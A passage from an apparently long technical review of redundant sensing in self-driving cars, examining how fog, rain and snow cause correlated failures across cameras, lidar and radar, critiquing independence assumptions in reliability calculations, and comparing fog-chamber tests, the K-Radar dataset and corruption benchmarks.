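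The attenuation of light in fog contradicts this, because a lidar in fog misses real objects as well as reporting ghosts. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, the lidar in the earlier example cannot detect a pedestrian in dark clothes 50 metres away, and only 14% of the pedestrian's contrast reaches a camera. Both miss rates rise in the same fog, so their covariance is positive.

Fog can make a lidar miss a pedestrian even if the lidar first detects the fog itself as an obstacle. Under the paper's definitions, a miss occurs only when a channel classifies a dangerous situation as safe, so a lidar that raises the alarm because of fog has not missed anything, even if it hasn't detected the pedestrian. But a car that treated fog as an obstacle would brake all the time, so its software has to filter out the false points. After filtering, the lidar reports an empty road, which is a miss if a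 pedestrian is there.

Majority voting makes the problem worse. If fog keeps both the camera and the lidar from detecting the pedestrian, the radar may still detect her but be outvoted two to one, as the one working sensor was near Pamplona. Braking whenever any channel detects something would avoid this, but it would cause many more false alarms.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added that a car would drive slowly in heavy fog, because channels that the fog affects can classify high speed as dangerous. They made this point about ghosts, but driving slowly would also help against misses, since a slow car can stop within the short distance its sensors still cover. Under a majority rule, however, the lidar could not slow the car alone. A second channel would also have to detect the fog and classify high speed as dangerous.

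### A hundred million hours

Weast (2020), who worked at Intel and Mobileye, went further in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* and dropped the constant c. He proposed one channel with only cameras and another with radar and lidar, each able to drive the car without the other. He calculated that if each channel fails once in 10,000 hours on average, they fail together only once in 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million hours, well beyond a goal of 10 million.

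The units do not work. Multiplying hours by hours gives square hours, and multiplying two failure rates gives failures per square hour. To get a rate of joint failures, one has to know how long a failure lasts. If both channels fail at the rate λ, independently, and each failure lasts a time τ, joint failures occur at the rate

2 × λ² × τ

because either channel can fail first, and the other then has the time τ in which to join it. With λ at one failure in 10,000 hours, failures that last an hour coincide once in 50 million hours, and failures that last a second coincide once in 180 billion hours. Weast's 100 million hours correspond to failures that last half an hour, a duration that the paper never mentions. For brief, independent glitches, the sum is far too pessimistic.

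The independence premise is a much bigger problem, and it errs in the other direction. Weast's examples of what might go wrong are mud on the front camera and large metal plates that confuse the radar, each of which affects only one kind of sensor. They do not include fog, which affects both the cameras in one channel and the lidar in the other, so the second channel has to rely on its radar.

Reliability engineers can include such causes with the simple beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from a shared cause that strikes both channels. Joint failures from that cause occur at the rate β × λ. If β is 1%, the two channels fail together once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as Weast calculated. Meeting the goal of 10 million hours would require β to be below about one in a thousand. In the example where fog slightly weakens the radar,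 the radar missed 1.8% of the pedestrians that the camera missed. If β were also 1.8%, the two channels would fail together about every 550,000 hours.

Weast's paper also contains two arithmetic errors. Driving 10 million hours at 30 miles per hour covers 300 million miles, not the 30 billion Weast gives. At the paper's figure of 50,000 hours between injury accidents for human drivers, the claimed 100 million hours would make the car 2,000 times as safe, not 10,000 times. Neither error affects the main argument, but a safety case that rests on a single multiplication needs careful arithmetic.

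### Correlated networks and the cost of proof

Even when the channels are separate, their neural networks may find the same things difficult. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, looked at both the statistics and the networks. They expressed the dependence as a correlation ρ, which is the covariance of the two channels' errors rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. For two channels with the same small error rate p,

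P(both err) ≈ ρ × p + p²

A small correlation can therefore account for most of the probability that both channels fail. The two cameras in the fog example have a correlation of 0.09 and p is 0.0011, so ρ × p is 82 times as large as p².

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many labelled camera images a manufacturer would need to prove that a car's perception is safer than human drivers. They started from German traffic deaths in 2019, about one per 250 million kilometres, and counted one image for every ten metres driven. They multiplied by 3 to reach 95% statistical confidence, by 10 because people expect machines to be safer than humans, and by 2 because perception should use up only half of the acceptable risk. The result, in their most optimistic case, is 1.5 trillion images. They acknowledged that several of these factors are guesses, but the guesses would have to be far too high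 for the test to be practical.

With two independent channels, the number of images needed falls to about 52 million, which a large company could manage. With a correlation of 0.01 between the channels, it rises to 37 billion.

Gottschalk and colleagues found that proving the correlation between channels is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. To get the full benefit of redundancy, the correlation ρ must be about as small as each channel's failure probability p. The uncertainty of a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, so showing that ρ is below p takes roughly 1/p² observations. Testing the whole system directly takes about as many, because its target failure probability, for two independent channels, is p².

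This holds if one knows only how often the channels err. Physics can replace some of the testing. For example, it does not take a trillion images to establish that fog hardly weakens radar waves. But physical knowledge covers only the causes that someone has thought of, and it does not extend to the neural networks.

In small experiments, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of simple networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs, and recorded which images each network got wrong. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was about 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs. Training them on separate images lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.66, while using a different network design or different starting values made hardly any difference. At a correlation of 0.58, two networks that each get 10% of the letters wrong would both be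 wrong on about 6% of them, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

They also tried to check whether the networks became independent once image difficulty was taken into account, since the covariance formula makes the same assumption about weather. They sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were. For networks trained on separate data, the correlation was still around 0.25 even in the group where it was weakest, which is too high for independence. This measure of difficulty is rough because it comes from the networks themselves, but the result suggests that the 100 joint misses in a million in the fog example are more likely an underestimate than an overestimate.

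Training the networks to make different errors had limited benefit. Gentle pressure lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and improved the pair's accuracy by almost one percentage point. Strong pressure lowered the correlation below 0.3, but mainly by reducing the networks' average accuracy from 91% to 72%.

Giving the networks different inputs helped most. In another experiment, five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation of their errors was about 0.25. All five were wrong on about 3% of the digits, which would have been close to zero if their errors had been independent. Five views of a digit are a poor substitute for a camera, a lidar and a radar, and none of the experiments involved weather. Gottschalk and colleagues said that their findings do not directly apply to physically different sensors. But the experiments do show that training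 networks separately does not guarantee that their errors will be independent.

### Models that allow for dependence

Statisticians can include the dependence between sensors' errors in their reliability calculations. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to shorten road tests, including exploiting redundancy. It describes how Berk and colleagues started from a requirement for the whole perception system and derived how reliable each sensor has to be. Berk and colleagues used a binomial model, which treats the sensors' errors as independent, and a beta-binomial model, which allows them to depend on each other.

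The beta-binomial model is like the weather example, but with a continuous range of conditions instead of two kinds of weather. For each pedestrian, the model draws a miss probability θ from a beta distribution, a curve that can be bell-shaped, flat or lopsided. Every channel then misses her with that same probability θ, independently of the others. The curve has two parameters, which can be chosen to match the average miss rate and the correlation between two channels. Nicola and Goyal (1990), in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, had already proposed this model for redundant programs.

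The table below applies the models to the fog example and gives misses per million pedestrians. Each camera has an average miss rate of 0.0011, and the beta-binomial model also uses the correlation of 0.09.

| Event | Binomial model (independent) | Beta-binomial model | Example with clear air and fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two cameras miss | 1.2 | 100 | 100 |
| All of three cameras miss | 0.0013 | 17 | 10 |
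| At least two of three cameras miss | 3.6 | 267 | 280 |

The beta-binomial model is much better than the binomial one. It matches the joint misses of two cameras exactly because the correlation was chosen to do so, but for three cameras it is off by two thirds. A single correlation for each pair does not determine how often three channels fail together. Eckhardt and Lee had already questioned in 1985 whether one correlation coefficient could describe failures whose probability varies with the input.

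All models of dependent failures need numbers that are hard to obtain. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) lists the beta-factor model as one option and notes that dependence is hard to estimate from such rare events. Betschinske and colleagues add that the analysis requires detailed knowledge of how the system is built, and that it may be invalid if it overlooks a shared weakness.

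Another approach is to model the causes of failure. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a perception system with two redundant kinds of sensor as a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Hidden or small objects can trigger failures in one kind, and dense traffic or distant objects in the other. The data did not come from a real system, but the example shows why separate lists of weaknesses do not guarantee independence. Dense traffic also hides more pedestrians, so it can affect both kinds of sensor. An engineer can draw that connection in the diagram and assign it a probability.

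Knowing the shared condition also greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. In the fog example, ordinary driving would have to include a million encounters with pedestrians to produce about 100 joint misses. Testing only in fog would produce as many in 10,000 encounters. Multiplying the resulting rate by the 1% of encounters that happen in fog gives fog's contribution to the overall joint miss rate. The engineers would still have to know how common such fog is and test in fog that resembles the fog on the road.

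*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) calculates collision rates by multiplying the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where an error leads to a collision, and treats the two as independent. Fog can break that assumption because it makes errors more frequent and may also make dangerous situations more common. If 91% of the errors happen in the 1% of driving that is foggy, and dangerous situations are three times as common there, the true collision rate is almost three times the product of the two averages.

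But Oboril and colleagues also split the driving into types of use and ranges of speed, did the multiplication within each, and added up the results. Adding a category for fog would put most of the missing collisions back into the sum. Fog, darkness and heavy rain are easy to list, but any condition that nobody has listed stays mixed into the averages of the other categories, where the multiplication gives wrong results without anyone noticing.

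## Sensors measured in fog chambers, rain rigs and real bad weather

The covariance formula requires the miss rate of each channel in each kind of weather. The formulas for fog and rain don't give this rate because they describe only the signal, and a miss also depends on the network that interprets it. Tests with real sensors come closer to measuring it. Researchers can choose and repeat the weather in a test hall, while road tests take place in real weather that they can't control.

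### One car in artificial rain and fog

Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, tested a camera, a lidar and a radar side by side in an indoor hall at the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt. The sensors stood still while a white Audi Q2 drove towards them from 20 metres away at 15 to 20 kilometres per hour. The hall's rain system produced 16 or 98 millimetres of rain per hour, and artificial fog cut visibility to about 8 metres. The study called the lower rain rate "light", though Zhang and colleagues use that term only for rain below 4 millimetres per hour. The researchers tested each kind of weather with the hall lit and dark. An indoor positioning system tracked the car, so they knew where it was even when a sensor did not detect it.

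The radar received plenty of echoes from the car in all conditions, with the most in dry air, slightly fewer in light rain and fog, and the fewest in heavy rain. Sezgin and colleagues suspect that water on the radar's cover caused some of the loss. The radar also detected the rain itself, up to about 5 metres away in light rain and 11 metres in heavy rain.

The lidar lost much more information about the car's shape. Even light rain removed a good deal of it, and fog removed the most. The number of lidar points on the ground fell from about 14,000 in dry air to 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog. Puddles deflected some of the laser beams in the rain, and backscatter from the fog left a ring of false points around the lidar.

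Sezgin and colleagues used YOLOv5, a common detection network, to find the car in camera images, and trained it on road recordings that include bad weather. In daylight fog, it detected the car with low confidence until the car came close. In the dark hall, its confidence was much lower still and it often missed the car, although nearly half of its training images showed night scenes. The hall was harder than most roads at night because the only light came from the car's own lamps.

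Fog weakened both the camera and the lidar but had little effect on the radar. In fog at night, only the radar still worked well. The radar did worst in heavy rain, which also weakened the lidar, but the camera performed much better in rain than in fog. No condition in the hall disabled all three sensors. The researchers judged each sensor by a different measure (the number of echoes, the spread of the points on the car, the network's confidence), none of which is a miss rate.

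The fog was much thicker than most fog on the road, which partly makes up for the short distances. The share of light that fog removes depends on the distance divided by the visibility, so 4 metres of this fog removed as much light as 50 metres of fog with a visibility of 100 metres. The hall is still an easier test for a lidar, because in clear air an echo from 4 metres is about 156 times as strong as one from 50 metres and can lose far more light before it becomes too weak to detect.

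Sezgin and colleagues also calculated the contrast of the camera images and used it in software that judges the state of the sensors. Contrast was highest in daylight fog, even though the network did badly there. Their measure describes how much brightness varies across the whole picture, so it can be high when the car itself barely stands out.

### Lidar in a fog chamber

In *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019), Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter of the carmaker Daimler measured how far away four lidars could detect an object in fog. They tested the lidars, which all had a wavelength of 0.905 micrometres, in a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France. The chamber is 30 metres long and can produce two kinds of fog, with average droplet diameters of 2 and 6 micrometres, according to *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which compares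 cameras there.

A person carried a half-metre-wide panel through the chamber on a pole, and the researchers recorded the distance at which each lidar stopped detecting it. When visibility was below 40 metres, all four lidars stopped detecting even a panel that reflects 90% of the light at well under 25 metres. In clear air, two of them can detect a similarly bright object at 120 metres.

The attenuation formula is consistent with this. At a visibility of 40 metres, it predicts that a lidar with a clear-air range of 120 metres will have a range of about 19 metres, and that a dark object detectable at 50 metres in clear air will be detectable at about 13 metres. Bijelic and colleagues concluded that a car relying on these lidars in dense fog could not make an emergency stop in time.

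In daytime fog, a camera may do better than a lidar, so the two sensors may fail at different distances. At a visibility of 40 metres, a dark object 25 metres away keeps about 9% of its contrast against the sky, which a camera can usually still record. At night the camera loses this advantage because light from the headlights crosses the fog twice, as the lidar's light does.

One of the lidars adjusts its laser power automatically. More power gave it a longer range in fog, but in bad weather it ran on average at level 5 of 7. Bijelic and colleagues suspect that the control software didn't raise the power further because strong echoes from nearby droplets made the signal appear good enough. Using several echoes from each pulse and adapting the noise threshold added only a few metres of range in total.

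The panels got wet in the fog and reflected more light straight back, so a lidar would probably lose sight of a dry object sooner. At a visibility of about 13 metres, all four lidars did worse in fog with small droplets than in fog with larger ones, but in thinner fog they did as well or better with small droplets.

### Snow and ice on the sensors

Precipitation can also settle on the sensors themselves, and testing only the air in front of them does not show this effect. Paek, Kong and Wijaya (2022), of the South Korean university KAIST, recorded it on real roads for *K-Radar*. Their car had cameras facing in four directions, two lidars on the roof and a 4D radar in the front grille. A 4D radar measures height as well as distance, horizontal direction and speed, which helps it locate objects in three dimensions.

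After five minutes of driving in heavy snow, snow covered the front camera's lens and the surfaces of the lidar and the radar. The sensors were in different places on the car, but they all faced forward, so the direction of travel was the coupling factor that exposed them to the snow.

The radar network detected cars about as well in heavy snow and sleet as in normal weather, while the lidar network did much worse. The network that used only radar data had an average precision for cars, in bird's-eye view, of 58.5 in normal weather, 56.6 in heavy snow and 60.3 in sleet. A similar network that used only lidar data scored 56.6, 30.8 and 23.1 in the same conditions.

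The lidar network still scored 57.8 in rain and 51.6 in light snow. Paek and colleagues explain the difference by what stays on the lidar's window. Raindrops slide off and light snow leaves little behind, but sleet freezes into a layer of frost and heavy snow piles up. If they are right, a dirty window impairs the lidar more than the weather in the air does, as in the earlier test where a layer of dust cut a lidar's range by three quarters. Paek and colleagues suggest adding wipers to lidars.

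Dry snow on the radar's cover does less harm than a film of water. The film in the earlier calculation would shorten a radar's range by about 26%. In the Ingolstadt hall, that could appear as only a small loss of echoes, because the car was never more than 20 metres away, and at that distance a radar receives much more signal than it needs.

### How much bad weather the road recordings contain

Researchers usually train and test detectors on public datasets of recorded drives, most of which contain little bad weather. Paek and colleagues report that KITTI, one of the oldest, has none. The Waymo dataset has overcast skies but no rain, and nuScenes has rain but no fog or snow. BDD100K includes fog, rain and snow but only camera images. RADIATE, a British dataset of 44,000 frames, covers the same weather with a camera, a radar and a lidar. But its lidar has only 32 beams, and its radar does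 not measure height.

K-Radar has 35,000 frames from cameras, lidars and a 4D radar. The radar records ten frames a second, so the dataset covers only about 58 minutes of driving. Its 58 recordings include about 21 minutes in normal conditions, 12 in sleet, 8 in rain, 6 in fog, 6 in heavy snow, 4 in light snow and 1 under overcast skies. About half of the frames are for training, so a score in heavy snow is based on roughly three minutes of driving. Frames a tenth of a second apart also show nearly the same scene, so a hundred of them test a detector much less thoroughly than a hundred separate encounters would.

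K-Radar's weather labels are rough. Heavy snow means more than one centimetre per hour, and fog means that distant objects look dim. Because K-Radar has no measured visibility, nobody can match its fog to conditions in a fog chamber or to the attenuation formula.

### One, two and three kinds of sensor

Before the K-Radar dataset, radar did poorly on its own. Paek and colleagues report that in 2022 the best lidar detector on nuScenes reached an mAP of 69.7, and the best radar detector only 4.9. The radars in nuScenes discard most of the weaker echoes and output a short list of points. A radar that scores 4.9 may help a lidar, but it is too weak to serve as a separate channel. K-Radar keeps the full radar signal, and the networks that use it do much better.

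*Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) presents ASF, a feature-level fusion network that can work with any combination of the three sensors. Its shared layers give more weight to the sensors that seem to be working. Paek and Kong trained it on every combination, so they could switch off a sensor in a test without retraining it. The table shows its scores for cars on K-Radar and the minutes recorded in each kind of weather.

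| Sensors | Normal | Fog | Rain | Light snow | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 40.7 | 84.4 | 41.0 | 66.1 | 45.9 | 56.5 |
| Lidar | 73.0 | 92.9 | 64.3 | 86.0 | 64.9 | 54.5 |
| Camera and radar | 49.1 | 84.6 | 44.6 | 66.5 | 46.0 | 57.2 |
| Camera and lidar | 78.3 | 93.4 | 69.4 | 87.3 | 64.2 | 57.1 |
| Lidar and radar | 77.7 | 95.5 | 71.0 | 91.0 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 78.8 | 93.7 | 72.9 | 91.2 | 74.2 | 65.8 |
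| Minutes recorded | 21 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 6 |

The radar scores twice as high in K-Radar's fog as in its normal weather because the scenes differ, not because fog improves radar. The fog data comes from mountain roads and roadside parking areas, while the normal-weather data includes alleyways full of parked cars. Paek and colleagues point to those alleyways to explain why detectors score higher under overcast skies than in normal weather. Comparing two sensors in the same weather is therefore safer than comparing one sensor in two kinds of weather.

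The lidar scores 32 points higher than the radar in normal weather and 2 points lower in heavy snow. The radar's own score is 16 points higher in heavy snow than in normal weather, so the snowy scenes were probably easier. The lidar's drop of 18.5 points may therefore understate the effect of the snow.

Adding the radar to the lidar helps most when the lidar is weak, raising the score by 4.7 points in normal weather, 9.5 in sleet and 10.9 in heavy snow. For buses and trucks in heavy snow, the lidar alone scored 37.8, the radar alone 51.2, and both together 68.9. These gains from combining different types of sensor roughly match the theory. Even with all three sensors, though, ASF scored 13 points lower for cars in heavy snow than in normal weather.

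The camera adds almost nothing in bad weather, but its contribution in this experiment is hard to judge. Alone, it scored only 14.9 in normal weather, so at most two of the car's three kinds of sensor were usable channels, even on a clear day. The network had to estimate distance from a single camera, and Paek and Kong trained the camera layers only on normal and overcast scenes because they considered the images of little use in bad weather. They give no scores for the camera alone in fog, rain or snow.

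Newer networks have recovered much of the lidar's loss. In 2022, the lidar network scored 26 points less than the radar network in heavy snow. In Paek and Kong's later test, it scored 3 points less for cars seen from above, 58.2 against 61.1. The later test used a different network and covered a wider strip of road, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the early result was at least partly due to a weakness of the lidar network.

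### Several networks in the same weather

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, compared fusion networks from several research groups on K-Radar. The next table combines some of their results with the scores for ASF. For these scores, a predicted box must overlap the true box by at least 50%, seen from above. The overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together.

| Network | Sensors | Normal | Sleet | Heavy snow |
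|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRN, with lidar added | Camera, lidar, radar | 71.1 | 44.3 | 49.1 |
| RobuRCDet, with lidar added | Camera, lidar, radar | 62.2 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| SAMFusion | Camera, lidar, radar | 57.7 | 47.9 | 51.6 |
| 3D-LRF | Lidar, radar | 62.1 | 37.7 | 36.0 |
| L4DR | Lidar, radar | 76.8 | 59.3 | 53.8 |
| L4DR with RAF | Camera, lidar, radar | 82.0 | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| ASF | Camera, lidar, radar | 86.7 | 78.3 | 70.9 |

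All seven networks score lower in sleet and heavy snow than in normal weather, although different groups designed them. In heavy snow, RobuRCDet loses 2 points and 3D-LRF loses 26, so the design of the network matters as well as the weather. Park and colleagues added lidar to CRN and RobuRCDet, which were originally camera-radar networks. The lidar raised CRN's score by 31 points in normal weather but only 9 in heavy snow. It raised RobuRCDet's by about 15 points in both.

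With so little test data, the scores are also unreliable. Paek and Kong list 64.1 for 3D-LRF in heavy snow, but Park and colleagues got 36.0 when they reproduced the network. In overcast weather, the two figures are 88.4 and 88.5. The 28-point gap in heavy snow is larger than most of the improvements that researchers report for that condition.

Park and colleagues also sorted K-Radar by what the camera could see instead of by the weather. In 9 of the 58 recordings, snow, rain or fog blocked the whole camera image. Two networks that use only lidar and radar scored lower in these recordings than in those with a clear camera image. L4DR fell from 77.0 to 59.0, and 3D-LRF fell from 68.8 to 38.8. The weather that blocked the camera therefore probably weakened the lidar or the radar too, though different traffic in those recordings may explain part of the drop.

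This comes closest to showing a common-cause failure of several kinds of sensor on the road. It also shows that a failing sensor can make its backup perform worse. When Park and colleagues added a camera to 3D-LRF in the usual way, its score in the blocked recordings fell further, to 25.4. Their method, RAF, learns to estimate which parts of the image are reliable and suppresses the rest. With RAF, the score was 38.4, almost the same as without a camera.

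RAF's total score of 82.0 on this benchmark is the highest in Park and colleagues' comparison, but that comparison leaves out ASF, for which Paek and Kong had already reported 87.2 in 2025. ASF is also about 10 points ahead of RAF in heavy snow.

### Average scores and joint misses

None of these experiments measured how often every sensor misses the same object, and the scores for single sensors are not enough to work it out. In heavy snow, Paek and Kong's lidar scored 54.5 and their radar 56.5. If, to simplify, these were the percentages of cars that each sensor detected, the lidar would miss 45.5% of the cars and the radar 43.5%. The share of cars missed by both could then be anywhere from 0% to 43.5%, and would be about 20% if the misses were independent.

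The score for lidar and radar together, 65.4, does not settle the question, because a fused network can detect some cars that a single-sensor network misses and miss others that it detects. A direct count would require running separate lidar, radar and camera networks with fixed thresholds and comparing lists of the cars each one missed.

The camera shows no objects in the blocked recordings, so any car that L4DR misses there counts as a failure of all three sensors. A detector's average precision cannot be much higher than the share of objects it finds at its lowest threshold, so L4DR's score of 59.0 means that it misses at most about 41% of the cars in those recordings. The true figure could be far lower, because false boxes also reduce the score.

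Average precision may also count a car as missed when the detector found it but placed the box badly. If a car is 4.5 metres long, a box of the right size that is 1.5 metres too far forward overlaps it by only 50%. That error would make little difference to emergency braking. For the radar in heavy snow, ASF's score falls from 56.5 to 30.7 when the required overlap rises from 30% to 50%, but the radar probably picked up many of the cars behind that drop.

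K-Radar's labels introduce the opposite error. Its annotators drew boxes in the lidar point cloud, and used the radar picture and a dashboard camera where snow or sleet had removed the lidar points. If a car did not show up in any of these, they had no reason to draw a box unless they inferred its position from neighbouring frames. Without a box, the benchmark would not count a miss. This affects joint misses more than any other kind of error, because no sensor helps the annotator in those cases. The positioning system in Ingolstadt avoids the problem because it locates the car without the sensors under test.

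### What the tests leave out

The chamber tests used one car or a few panels as targets, at short distances. A car at 20 metres is large and returns a strong echo, but a vehicle on a country road has to detect pedestrians much farther away. The sensors in Ingolstadt also stood still, so the test did not include spray from other cars or rain driven onto the glass by the vehicle's speed.

Artificial weather may not match real weather either. The droplets in the Clermont-Ferrand fog average 2 or 6 micrometres across, only a few times the wavelength of a lidar's light. At that size, the amount of light lost depends on the wavelength, so natural fog with larger droplets could weaken the camera's and the lidar's signals in different proportions from artificial fog of the same visibility. Rain from nozzles a few metres up may also fall more slowly than real rain, because large drops need a longer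 fall to reach full speed.

K-Radar was recorded in real weather, but only in two areas of South Korea. Its published scores cover cars, buses and trucks up to 72 metres ahead. They exclude the pedestrians and cyclists in the dataset, who reflect light and radio waves more weakly than vehicles do and are more likely to die in a collision. The six minutes of heavy snow include no cloudburst, dust storm or fog with a measured visibility.

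The training data also contains the same kinds of weather as the test data. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that this is true of many evaluations, which seldom test weather types that the network has not trained on. A network's score in sleet therefore measures its performance after training on sleet. An operator cannot use that score to predict how the network will perform in freezing fog if it has never trained on it.

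## Benchmarks that add artificial weather to driving data

K-Radar's snowy recordings show different roads and traffic from its clear ones, so nobody can tell exactly how much of a lower score comes from the snow. Corruption benchmarks avoid this problem by using software to add fog, snow, rain or strong sunlight to existing recordings. Researchers run the same detector on the clean and altered versions of each scene, so any difference in the score comes from the artificial weather.

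These benchmarks also have more complete labels. Annotators drew the boxes on the original data, so failing to detect a car that the simulated fog hides from every sensor still counts as a miss. In K-Radar, a car hidden from every sensor might never have received a box.

### How the benchmarks work

Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) created KITTI-C and nuScenes-C in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*. They designed 27 corruptions, most of which imitate sensor noise, motion or misalignment. Four imitate weather: snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight. Each corruption has five levels of severity, and the published score is the average over all five. Researchers still use these benchmarks to test new fusion detectors, as in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026).

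The corruptions apply only to the validation data, which researchers keep out of training, so the detectors train on the original recordings, without artificial weather. For nuScenes, the validation data is 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, recorded with six cameras and a lidar.

Separate programs add simulated weather to the camera and lidar data of the same scene. For lidar, the program uses physical models to calculate how fog weakens each echo with distance. Where the backscatter from the droplets would be stronger than the echo from the object, it replaces the real point with a false one closer to the car. To simulate sunlight, it adds large random errors to the positions of points in the direction of the sun. For camera images, the program applies visual effects that other researchers developed to test image classifiers.

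### Detectors on the same artificial weather

The table gives mAP on nuScenes-C for the ten detectors that Dong and colleagues tested.

| Detector | Sensors | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | Sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | Camera | 23.9 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| PGD | Camera | 23.2 | 2.3 | 13.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 |
| DETR3D | Camera | 34.7 | 5.1 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 34.7 |
| BEVFormer | Camera | 41.7 | 5.7 | 25.0 | 32.8 | 41.7 |
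| PointPillars | Lidar | 27.7 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 24.5 | 23.7 |
| SSN | Lidar | 46.7 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 41.6 | 40.3 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| FUTR3D | Camera and lidar | 64.2 | 52.7 | 58.4 | 53.2 | 57.7 |
| TransFusion | Camera and lidar | 66.4 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |
| BEVFusion | Camera and lidar | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 | 64.4 |

The four camera detectors differ in design, but all of them do worst in snow and best in sunlight. FCOS3D and PGD process each image separately, while DETR3D and BEVFormer combine the views of all six cameras. Simulated snow removes 85% to 92% of each detector's score, and rain removes 40% to 46%. A car that used two of these detectors as its channels would have almost no working detector in this snow. Design matters more in fog, where DETR3D and BEVFormer lose about a fifth of their score and FCOS3D and PGD lose almost half.

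The lidar detectors keep at least 94% of their scores in simulated snow and rain. Fog lowers their scores more, by 26% for CenterPoint, so it is the only weather in nuScenes-C that clearly weakens every camera and lidar detector in the table. Simulated snow comes close to testing what happens when only the cameras fail.

All three fused detectors score between 53 and 55 in fog, although their clean scores differ by 4 points. They still beat CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, by about 10 points, so a weakened camera and lidar together are more useful than the weakened lidar alone. Fusion helps less in snow. BEVFusion leads CenterPoint by 9 points on clean data and 10 in rain, fog and sunlight, but only 7 in snow, where FUTR3D scores 3 points below CenterPoint. These are different networks, so the gaps do not measure the camera's contribution exactly.

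In simulated bad weather on KITTI-C, most lidar-only detectors did better than those that fuse lidar with camera images. The fused detectors EPNet and Focals Conv scored 82.7 and 85.9 for cars on clean data, but 44.4 and 44.6 in fog. All six lidar-only detectors did better in fog, five of them by 20 to 35 points. In snow, five of the six beat both fused detectors, and in rain four did. Dong and colleagues explain that a good image helps a fused network cope with noisy lidar data, but a bad image misleads it. When they added noise to both inputs of Focals Conv, its accuracy fell below that of lidar-only detectors. Similarly, on K-Radar, adding a blocked camera to a lidar-radar network lowered its score.

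KITTI-C and nuScenes-C use similar artificial weather, yet most detectors lose far more accuracy on KITTI-C. Dong and colleagues suggest that the rain in the nuScenes training data prepared the detectors trained on it for bad weather. The scoring rules may matter too. On KITTI-C, a predicted car must overlap the real one by 70%, so a box that is 1.5 metres too far forward counts as a miss. nuScenes-C scores each box against four distance limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres), and the same box counts as correct under the last two.

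### Corrupting one sensor, then both

To isolate the effect of a shared cause, researchers can compare a fused detector's loss when one sensor is degraded with its loss when both are. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, did this for seven fusion networks. All had trained on clean nuScenes data. The researchers applied heavy fog to the lidar, to the cameras, and then to both, and did the same with snow. They wrote that earlier work corrupted only one sensor at a time, which is wrong, since nuScenes-C already corrupts both. But their results show the separate and joint losses side by side, as mAP:

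| Network | Clean | Fog: lidar | Fog: cameras | Fog: both | Snow: lidar | Snow: cameras | Snow: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUTR3D | 67.4 | 60.6 | 64.6 | 59.6 | 61.4 | 43.4 | 32.5 |
| UVTR | 65.4 | 56.2 | 62.8 | 56.1 | 59.2 | 57.6 | 49.9 |
| TransFusion | 67.3 | 59.4 | 64.5 | 58.0 | 61.5 | 63.0 | 55.9 |
| AD_BEVFusion | 67.9 | 59.9 | 65.4 | 58.1 | 62.0 | 63.4 | 56.7 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 63.3 | 65.9 | 58.9 | 64.8 | 63.0 | 56.4 |
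| MetaBEV | 68.6 | 62.8 | 66.0 | 59.6 | 64.7 | 63.3 | 56.5 |
| Network by Ding and colleagues | 69.5 | 65.6 | 68.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 | 64.1 | 58.4 |

Every network does worst when the bad weather affects both sensors. BEVFusion loses 3.7 points when snow affects only the lidar, 5.5 when it affects only the cameras and 12.1 when it affects both, more than the 9.2 points the separate losses add up to. All seven networks lose more in joint snow than the sum of their separate losses, by 0.8 to 4.9 points. This would be expected if each sensor normally compensates for the other but can't when snow weakens both.

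The effect is less consistent in fog, where only three of the seven lose more than the sum. UVTR scores almost the same with fog on both sensors as with fog on the lidar alone. Adding up losses is also a rough test, because a point of mAP does not always represent the same number of missed objects.

Ding and colleagues also applied motion blur, which a rough road could cause by shaking both sensors. BEVFusion scored 57.6 with only the lidar blurred, 64.2 with only the cameras blurred and 50.8 with both blurred. Vibration can therefore weaken redundant sensors together, as bad weather does.

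Their own network separates information that camera and lidar share, such as an object's position and size, from information that only one of them provides. Three sub-networks specialise in lidar, camera and combined data, and the network gives more weight to whichever seems most reliable. The idea is that fog blurs the image but weakens the lidar mainly at long range, so each sensor keeps a different part of the shared information. In joint fog, the network scores 4.3 points more than the next best method. Its lead is only 1.7 points in joint snow and 1.4 in joint motion blur.

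### Why some fusion networks cope better

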